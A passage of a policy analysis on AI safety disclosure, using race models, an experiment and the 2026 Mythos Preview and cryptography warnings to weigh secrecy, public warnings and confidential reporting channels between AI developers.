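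A total of zero would reveal every developer's count, since none would have an incident on record with the Office. But readers would learn little about safety from it, because it would not include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. To interpret a low total, they would need to know how many less serious events fell below the threshold, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report those.

The usual ways of protecting small groups do not work very well here. Combining figures from California, New York and Europe would add incidents but hardly any developers, because mostly the same companies report in all three places. Combining several years would make individual incidents harder to trace, but lawmakers would learn about a problem long after they could have responded to it. Reporting a range, such as "fewer than five", hides a single incident but also an increase from one to four.

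A more promising option is to report causes instead of counts. New York's office may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could explain how a monitoring system failed and how the developer repaired it, leaving out the date, the product and the number of cases. Other developers could then look for the same weakness in their own systems. This approach would work best for faults that several developers are likely to share, because explaining an unusual fault may reveal which developer had it.

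## When developers learn how close their rivals are

A test report on an AI model shows rivals how capable the model is as well as how safe. A developer that learns it is slightly behind may skip some testing to catch up, and one that learns it is far ahead may take its time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of this problem and concludes that knowing more about each other's progress can lead developers to take more risks. This supports keeping capability confidential, but only in part of the mathematical model's range.

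### The race model

Several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

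Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 developers don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score, which is enough for the weakest developer to overtake the strongest at μ = 0.5 but usually not at μ = 10.

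With two developers, the formulas come from weighing one gain against one loss. Cutting safety a little raises a developer's chance of winning, and winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races the developer would have won anyway.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each developer expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε lowers a developer's expected payoff by ε/2. The same cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which adds esε/μ to its expected payoff. Developers choose s = μ/(2e), where the two effects balance, or full safety if that figure is above 1.

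If each developer knows its own capability x but not its rival's, a strong developer has more room for safety than a weak one. Suppose both choose a safety level of kx. A developer with capability x wins with probability x/μ, so its expected loss from cutting safety by ε is εx/μ. Because stronger rivals also choose more safety, scores are closer together than capabilities, and an extra ε of score lets a developer pass a rival who is ε/(1 − k) more capable. The expected gain is ekxε/((1 − k)μ). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e), so s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

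If everyone knows both capabilities, only the gap Δ between them matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second developer must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it gives up, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore prefers to give up when the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at full safety if the gap is at least e.

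Averaging the winner's risk over all possible capabilities gives the chance of a disaster:

| Two developers | Nobody knows | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.9, μ = 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but a disclosure rule can't bring it about. Armstrong and colleagues thought organizations were close to that condition in 2013, when they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their own models extensively, so the practical choice is between the last two columns, where a developer's results either stay confidential or become public.

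### Close leaders and weak winners

Secrecy is safer in the first row of the table, where two strong developers have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.95 and wins with a 5% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind, cuts its safety level to 0.1, and wins with a 90% risk of disaster.

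With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, public knowledge is safer. The stronger developer, not knowing how weak its rival is, chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk. Had it known, it would have taken every precaution and still won. Public knowledge therefore makes a leader cut corners when a rival is close behind. When each developer knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if that capability is low.

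Secrecy is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which requires both developers to be weak. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that the two are close falls only as 1/μ, which is why the difference in the last row is so large.

In the second row, capability matters so little that every developer behaves like a weak one. Under secrecy, even a developer with the maximum capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 1/3. Under publicity, the leader can choose a higher level whenever the gap is above 1/6. Lower enmity also increases safety, because a rival that would be fairly content to lose soon stops trying to catch up. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety under publicity for a given gap, but raises a developer's safety under secrecy by only a third.

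The formulas imply that publicity is always safer when μ is below e and e is below 1. For μ of at least 1 + e, publicity is riskier if

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e)

With e = 0.5, for example, secrecy becomes the safer policy once μ passes 1.67.

The number of developers also affects the risk. At e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two developers to five lowers the risk under secrecy from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be weak. Under publicity it raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. But at e = 1 and μ = 2, five developers face a risk of about 67% under both secrecy and publicity. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a newer race model and finds that when there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving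 it has negative expected value.

Secrecy may also increase enmity between developers, an effect the formulas leave out. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between developers to reduce enmity, but note that keeping knowledge secret can make this harder. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, secrecy is slightly safer than publicity, with a risk of 19% compared with 23%. If secrecy made developers more suspicious and raised e to about 0.66, this advantage would disappear.

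### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck. They applied a similar model to two states building a dangerous military technology, and gave the side whose score is ahead by d a probability of winning of

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

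The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches the 2013 model. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

Luck has the most effect on the races that publicity makes dangerous. Suppose two developers know they are exactly level. Without luck, each would cut its safety to zero. With luck, cutting safety by ε raises the chance of winning by only mε/4, so the gain is esmε/4 and the loss is still ε/2. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of s = 2/(em). With e = 0.9, s is 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.37 at m = 6, and both developers take every precaution when m is below about 2.2.

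Developers who know only their own capability are slower to reduce their risk-taking as luck matters more to the outcome. The typical winner is well ahead of the typical loser, so a little luck hardly changes anyone's chances, and weak developers continue to cut corners. Making capabilities public therefore becomes safer than keeping them secret as the role of luck grows, until the race is so random that nobody takes risks in either case.

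Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate this with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. Secrecy is riskier than publicity below about m = 6 and safer above it. The number 6 has no general significance. The table shows that the two policies are equally risky at these settings when there is no luck, so the advantage of secrecy above m = 6 must shrink again as m becomes very large. With e = 0.5 and the same μ, publicity would be safer even in a perfectly decisive race, where the 2013 formulas give a risk of 31% under publicity and 36% under secrecy.

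(Their paper also gives a condition for publicity to be riskier when there is no luck. It has a cube where the condition above has its first square, which does not fit the 2013 formulas.)

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Much current AI development refines or enlarges earlier models, which suggests a high m, but a new training method might still put a smaller developer ahead.

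In a summary of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that leading AI companies published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the 2013 prediction. They thought moderate uncertainty about the path of research explained this, but warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own. Their explanation is possible, but the observation doesn't show how much the same companies would have invested in safety if they had kept their results secret.

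### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, two of which began in October 1957. That month the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, but by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. In the model's terms, a country that wrongly believed it was weak took risks that accurate public information might have prevented.

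In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower had treated speed as a low priority for the American satellite program, but he raised its priority after Sputnik. The United States launched its own satellite in January 1958, after a failed attempt in December. Here, public proof that a rival was slightly ahead led to a hurried response.

In the other two cases, nobody raced. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. Most countries that could develop nuclear weapons have instead joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, knowing they are far behind the nuclear powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues thus have an example of each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap.

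Four examples chosen to fit four predictions are weak evidence, and the details do not all support the model. The United States had learned by 1961 that its estimates were wrong, yet most of its buildup, from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, came after that. The missile gap also involved a public lie, which is different from silence. Sputnik fits awkwardly because the Americans sped up after losing the race to launch the first satellite, whereas in the model the loser has nothing left to do.

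The cases also provide better evidence about speed or the number of weapons than about safety. The history of the atomic bomb, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate decisiveness, is more relevant to safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. The United States then spent heavily on it and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The war encouraged this, and greater certainty about the technology may have as well.

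### An experiment with paired players

An experiment can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in historical cases. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzes 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds.

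Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players who had played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development when their rival had just made an unsafe choice. That fits the worry that one company's corner-cutting spreads to others. But the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others.

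The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

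Even a strong effect of falling behind would not show that secrecy is better, because the experiment had no condition in which rivals' progress was hidden. Players always saw their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas in the race model a disaster harms everyone. A useful next experiment would hide the rival's position from half the pairs and make both players lose winnings in a disaster.

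### One choice and one winner

Both race models assume that each side chooses its safety level once, but AI developers release systems repeatedly and can respond to what rivals do. Repeated interaction could reverse the case for secrecy, because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their internal progress for longer.

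The models also assume that one developer wins. In reality, several companies sell advanced AI at once, and a company in third place can still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax part of this assumption by letting the loser's safety count toward the overall risk. If it counts as much as the winner's, then at e = 1 and μ = 2, with no luck, the risk rises from 0% to 50% when neither side knows its own or the other's capability, and from 33% to 67% when each side knows its own. Each side's precautions slow only that side, but it gets only half the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. In their simulations, the risk also rises under public information.

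Neither change shows which disclosure rule is best for today's industry, but both weaken the original argument. A developer in close second has the strongest possible reason to cut corners when there is only one prize. If second place is also profitable, enmity (e) is lower, which favors publicity.

### What a regulator could keep hidden

Confidentiality can affect a race only if rivals would not learn the same facts some other way. Anyone can test a released model on public benchmarks, so a regulator can't hide the model's capabilities for long. But the regulator may be able to keep progress on unreleased models confidential.

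Outsiders can examine such progress without publishing it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about the models' capabilities for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR first wrote private reports. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argued that, for risks from misaligned AI, assessing a company periodically was much more promising than assessing a single model at release. Periodic assessments would also give the assessor a better view of how far apart the developers are.

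The race model's result on secrecy changes if only unreleased progress is hidden. Suppose benchmarks show that two developers' released models are level, and each developer has made some further progress that its rival can't see. The progress they share cancels out, so μ measures only the hidden part and is likely to be small. If hidden progress ranges from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the second row of the table applies, and the risk is 78% under secrecy and 67% under publicity. Keeping internal capability confidential is safer in this model only if companies can hide large differences from each other.

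A regulator who knew both capabilities could try to reassure developers by telling them only when they are far apart, but they would then take silence as a sign of a close race. At μ = 2, a developer with a capability of 1.5 initially sees a 50% chance that its rival is within 0.5 of it. If the regulator announces every gap above 1, silence raises that chance to 67%. If the regulator instead announces a random half of those gaps, silence raises the chance to only 57%, but half of the leaders who could safely slow down never find out.

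One developer has made a safety commitment that depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the case in which the company has, or will soon have, a model that could replace all its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

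This resembles how the leader behaves under public information, taking more care when the gap is wide and less when it is narrow. Secrecy among developers could stop the commitment from ever taking effect, because Anthropic would lack the required evidence. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often not have enough information to know whether the conditions apply, though it adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

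Another commitment in the same policy depends on rivals' safety instead of their capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it does. A rule that published each developer's precautions but kept its unreleased capabilities confidential would help Anthropic carry out this commitment without revealing how close the race is. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a convincing argument that a model is safe usually has to include details of what the model can do.

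## A public safety warning that also informs a rival

A developer that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has built a model with that capability. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic told the public and its rivals at the same time that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic used a program called Project Glasswing to give it to organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

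### Who learned what from Mythos Preview

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic told the public that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave technical details only of flaws that were already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of the details. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the text, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check whether the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had written the text by April 7, but not that the flaw is real.

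Selected defenders got much more. Eleven partners and over 40 other organizations could use the model itself, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Maintainers received reports on flaws in their own software. Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

Rivals could read everything the public could, including benchmark results. Anthropic said the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning. Google, a major rival, was also a defender, as one of the eleven partners.

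Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes as a natural interpretation for a competitor. On April 14, OpenAI expanded its own program that gives trusted security workers access to its models' cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

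The public record can't establish that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's warning, although it looks that way. OpenAI's program had been running since February, and nobody outside the company knows what it had planned for April. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up research. Because Anthropic published benchmark results alongside the warning, nobody can separate their effects.

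There is better evidence that developers chase each other's progress in general. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The company started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough. That result posed no danger, though, so the episode doesn't show what a rival does when news of a breakthrough includes a reason to be careful.

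### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic's next major warning, issued jointly with OpenAI, gave rivals far less to go on. On December 2, three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and didn't describe their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders couldn't tell which company had been ahead.

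A vague warning can alarm the public and move markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, noted that nobody had explained whether the weaknesses merely undermined some mathematical assumptions or broke the encryption completely. Without that explanation, people online feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), whose title comes from a US official's attempt to calm people down.

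Readers had some reason to treat the secrecy as bad news. In July, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic stressed in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither attack affected systems in use. If a company publishes its harmless findings, an unpublished one is probably more serious.

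Defenders could act without knowing the secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods and move faster to newer standards. These instructions resemble the recommendations in Bergemann and Morris's investment example, where people learn what to do but not why.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also vouched for the finding publicly, telling journalists that it was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

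### How a warning can speed up a rival

Ding's model removes the benchmark scores and asks what a rival would infer from the warning alone. It has two developers, and events happen in this order:

1. The first developer tests its system and either finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability or does not. It also knows whether its research has reached an advanced milestone, which the rival can't see.
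2. If it has evidence, it decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing has a cost, such as paying for independent validation or removing details that would help attackers, and the cost varies from case to case.
3. If defenders see a warning, they patch the affected systems, which lowers the chance of an accident.
4. The rival sees whether there was a warning. It then keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run. Accelerating raises the chance of an accident.

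The warning proves that the danger is real without mentioning the developer's progress. However, more advanced developers find dangerous capabilities more often, so the rival still learns something about that progress. This gives the rival a reason to speed up, because catching up is worth more when the other company is ahead and the market is still open. But proof of the danger is also a reason not to speed up, since an accident would hurt both companies.

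In Ding's numerical example, 20% of tests find a danger. Of the developers that find one, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't. A rival that accelerates gains 10 if the first developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way it loses 3, plus another 3 if the danger is confirmed. With no news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule. If it saw a dangerous finding picked at random, it would expect to gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 and would accelerate. Once a danger is confirmed, the rival breaks even at a 60% chance that the developer is advanced.

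Voluntary warnings are not a random sample of dangerous findings, because the developer decides whether to publish. If the rival accelerates, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses only 1. Let b be the developer's return to reporting and x the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning. An advanced developer publishes if its cost is below b − 3x, and a less advanced one if its cost is below b − x. Since costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, the rival's posterior is

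chance that the developer is advanced = 0.7(b − 3x) / [0.7(b − 3x) + 0.3(b − x)]

Suppose the return b is 4. If the rival never accelerated after a warning, advanced developers would be as willing to warn as others. The rival's posterior that a developer who warns is advanced would then be 70%, and it would want to accelerate every time. If the rival always accelerated, so many advanced developers would stay silent that the posterior would fall to 44%, and the rival would no longer want to accelerate. In the only equilibrium with warnings, the rival accelerates with probability x = b/6.6, or 60.6%, and the posterior is exactly 60%, which leaves the rival indifferent. A developer whose reporting cost is 3 then warns if it is less advanced but stays silent if it is advanced, even with the same evidence of danger.

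### Rewarding developers for warnings

A government that wants more warnings could pay developers to report or offer them legal protection. Suppose this raises the return from 4 to 5. If the rival kept accelerating 60.6% of the time, more developers would report. Reports from advanced developers would rise by a larger proportion, because fear of the rival had kept more of them silent, so the posterior would rise to about 63%. The rival would then gain from accelerating every time, which would again deter advanced developers from reporting. In the new equilibrium, the rival accelerates 75.8% of the time and the posterior is back at 60%.

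The reward therefore brings in more warnings and makes each one more likely to set off a race, without changing the rival's belief about who is sending them. An official who counted warnings, checked their technical quality and estimated how advanced the senders were would see only improvement, even though the overall frequency of acceleration rises with the square of the return. Doubling the return from 2 to 4 raises that frequency from 0.6% to 2.6% of all tests.

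Whether this is worth it depends on the accident risk. In the example, patching after a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration after a dangerous finding raises it by 4. The last column shows the effect averaged over all tests, including the 80% that find nothing. Without warnings, the average chance of an accident would be 3.6%.

| Return to reporting | Advanced developers that report a danger | Others that report a danger | Acceleration after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
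|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (lowest risk with public warnings only) | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel as well | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8.3% | −0.159 |

A modest reward helps, but a return above 4.95 makes public warnings worse than no warnings. At a return of 7, developers report so many dangers that the rival always does better by accelerating, and the posterior probability rises slightly, to 60.9%.

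The posterior stays exactly fixed only because the model has a single rival whose costs everyone knows. Ding shows that if the rival's costs are uncertain, a reward raises the posterior a little, but reports and acceleration still increase together.

### Why unrewarded warnings lower risk

Without a reward, a developer in Ding's model has reason to publish only because patching lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Ding sets the developer's loss from that accident at 25, so a 3-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth 0.75. The developer weighs this against the cost of publishing, the business it may lose to a faster rival, and the extra accident risk from the rival's acceleration. It therefore publishes only if patching prevents more accidents than the acceleration is expected to cause. In the first row of the table, patching removes 3 points of risk and the rival's response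 adds back less than half a point.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, but it requires the developer to have nothing else to gain. It also compares warnings with silence, which can be an equilibrium too. When the return is 1 or less, developers may all stay quiet because they expect a rival to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because a less advanced developer has more to gain than an advanced one from speaking first.

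Altman's remark about marketing implies that Anthropic was rewarded for its warning. There were commercial benefits. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for the model once their credits ran out, and Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. Neither fact shows that the warning increased risk, but Anthropic's decision to publish doesn't by itself prove that the warning reduced it. The guarantee would also fail if patching mostly protected a developer's own customers while a rival's faster progress endangered other people.

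Compulsory publication removes the developer's choice. Rivals would then see every dangerous finding, 70% of which come from advanced developers, and would accelerate each time. In the example, this raises accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, a worse result than any in the table. This outcome depends on acceleration adding more risk than patching removes, and nobody has measured either effect for AI. If acceleration added 2 points instead of 4, compulsory publication would lower risk by 0.2 points, because defenders would hear about every danger.

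### Adding a confidential channel

The developer could instead report to defenders without the rival knowing, as the statutory channels in California, New York and the EU are meant to allow. Ding assumes this channel reaches fewer defenders, so patching removes only 2 points of risk. With the same external reward as before, the developer gets 3.75 from a confidential report and 4 from a public warning.

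An advanced developer gives up 0.25 by choosing confidentiality and avoids an expected loss of 3x, where x is the probability that the rival accelerates after a public warning. The two are equal when x is 8.3%. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced developer would report in confidence, only less advanced ones would issue public warnings, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If it accelerated less often, every advanced developer would go public and the rival would always accelerate. At 8.3%, about a third of the advanced developers that report choose confidentiality, and all the less advanced ones go public. After a public warning, the rival still believes there is a 60% chance that the developer is advanced.

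Most of the gain comes from public warnings, which have become much less likely to provoke a rival. More developers of both kinds now report, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Offering a confidential channel therefore makes public warnings safer, even for developers who don't use that channel. It also limits the damage from large rewards, because the gap between the channels stays at 0.25 and acceleration can't rise above 8.3% as long as both offer the same reward.

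If a government had to choose between a public channel and a confidential one, public-only reporting would lower risk more when

share that report publicly × (3 − 4x) > share that report in confidence × points of risk removed by confidential patching

Each side gives the number of points by which reporting lowers risk, averaged over dangerous findings. With the reward used in the last row of the table, public-only reporting lowers risk more only if confidential patching removes less than about 0.44 points, roughly a seventh of what public patching removes. With no reward, it lowers risk more if confidential patching removes less than about 2.2 points, or three-quarters of what public patching removes. Rewards favor the confidential channel because they increase acceleration only when the rival can see the warnings.

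The number of people who must act also matters. A private report to OpenBSD's maintainers reaches most of the people needed to repair it. But replacing a common type of encryption takes work by nearly every organization that uses it, and a secret report to one agency can't bring that about. The December disclosure addressed this with a report to a government, followed by a vague public warning.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

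*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, drops Ding's assumption that a warning proves the danger. In it, two competing developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A developer would benefit if its rival stopped to deal with a danger, so the rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk.

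In the model, developers fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A developer that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can also destroy trust in shared evidence generally. A warning is most credible only when the rival can almost verify it for itself.

A calculation connects the two results. Suppose a serious danger exists 20% of the time, developers always warn when it does, and they issue exaggerated warnings in 40% of the other cases. A warning then means a 38% chance of real danger. If the rival will act once that chance reaches 50%, it needs to be able to expose only 38% of exaggerated warnings for the remaining warnings to be convincing. If it requires a 90% chance, it must be able to expose 93%, which is close to verifying everything.

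Disbelief is dangerous in Ding's model too. A rival might dismiss the danger as marketing but still take the warning as a sign of progress. It would then see a downside of only 3 to accelerating, so it would accelerate whenever it put the chance that the developer is advanced above 30%. At a return of 4, it would always accelerate. Even if defenders believed the warning and patched, accident risk would rise by about 0.027 percentage points instead of falling by 0.024.

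A rival might also believe the warning and still not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that even a limited disaster would barely slow the players unless it led to new liability rules or made them share the winnings. The disaster would speed them up if they held certain beliefs. For instance, a developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has more reason to finish first when the possible disaster looks worse.

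The two disclosures of 2026 differed in how well outsiders could check them. Outsiders could examine the repaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and Glasswing partners could test the model themselves. For the December disclosure, the public had to rely on the word of the companies and two governments, and the British government had learned of the discovery from the American one. Rivals without a security clearance could check it no better than the public could.

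### Several rivals and an open lead

The developer in Ding's model has only one rival, while Anthropic has many. If three rivals each independently accelerated after 8.3% of public warnings, at least one would accelerate after 23% of them. Developers would expect this and become more reluctant to issue public warnings, so the model's numbers don't apply directly to a larger industry.

Rivals can also warn together. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A warning with so many signatories gives little information about who is ahead, but a general letter also doesn't confirm a particular flaw, so defenders learn less about what to repair.

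The December statement jointly announced a specific discovery. It hid the order of the two companies from outsiders but revealed that AI could find weaknesses of this kind. The Navier–Stokes episode suggests that knowing a result is possible can be enough to start a search for it. The companies pointed out that American laboratories were not the only ones.

News of a developer's progress also speeds up a rival only if the rival could still catch up in time to profit. Otherwise, the news would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have less to fear from disclosure. OpenAI reached its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity within five months of the Mythos announcement, which suggests that a rival could still catch up with Anthropic, although OpenAI's threshold is not a direct comparison of the two models.

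### Confidential channels that leak

The limits on access to Mythos Preview failed the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model that day and had used it regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from previously leaked information about the company's practices. The group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

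The cryptography findings leaked in stages. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the results. On November 25, ten days before the joint statement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Basu and Sabin (2026) reported his remarks three days later in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*.

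Two days after the statement, the New York Times named the type of encryption affected. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes the report. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that the weakness affected a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing and banking apps, among other things. They also said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. If they were right, they had revealed both the type of algorithm and the rough order of discovery, which the companies had tried to keep secret. It is unknown whether rumors of Anthropic's result prompted OpenAI to look for the weakness.

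In Ding's model, a leak reveals more than a public warning does, because only advanced developers use the confidential channel. The rival is 60% sure that the sender is advanced after a public warning but certain after a leaked confidential report, so it would accelerate after every leak.

Ding assumes that reports never leak, but the example can be extended to include leaks. The risk of a leak makes the confidential channel less attractive to advanced developers. For each percentage point of leak risk, the chance that a public warning triggers acceleration rises by one percentage point, which makes the two channels equally attractive again. If one report in five leaks to the rival before it sets its schedule, a public warning triggers acceleration 28% of the time, and the reduction in accident risk falls from 0.159 to 0.097 percentage points, still four times the reduction from public warnings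 alone. If more than about 52% of reports leak, no developer uses the confidential channel.

This calculation counts only what a rival learns. A leak that showed attackers how to exploit a flaw could do far more harm. The calculation also assumes that developers file a report only when they have found something, so a rival who learns that a report exists can infer that its developer found something. If all developers had to report at regular intervals, as California and New York require for internal use of AI models, a rival would learn nothing from the fact that one of them had filed.

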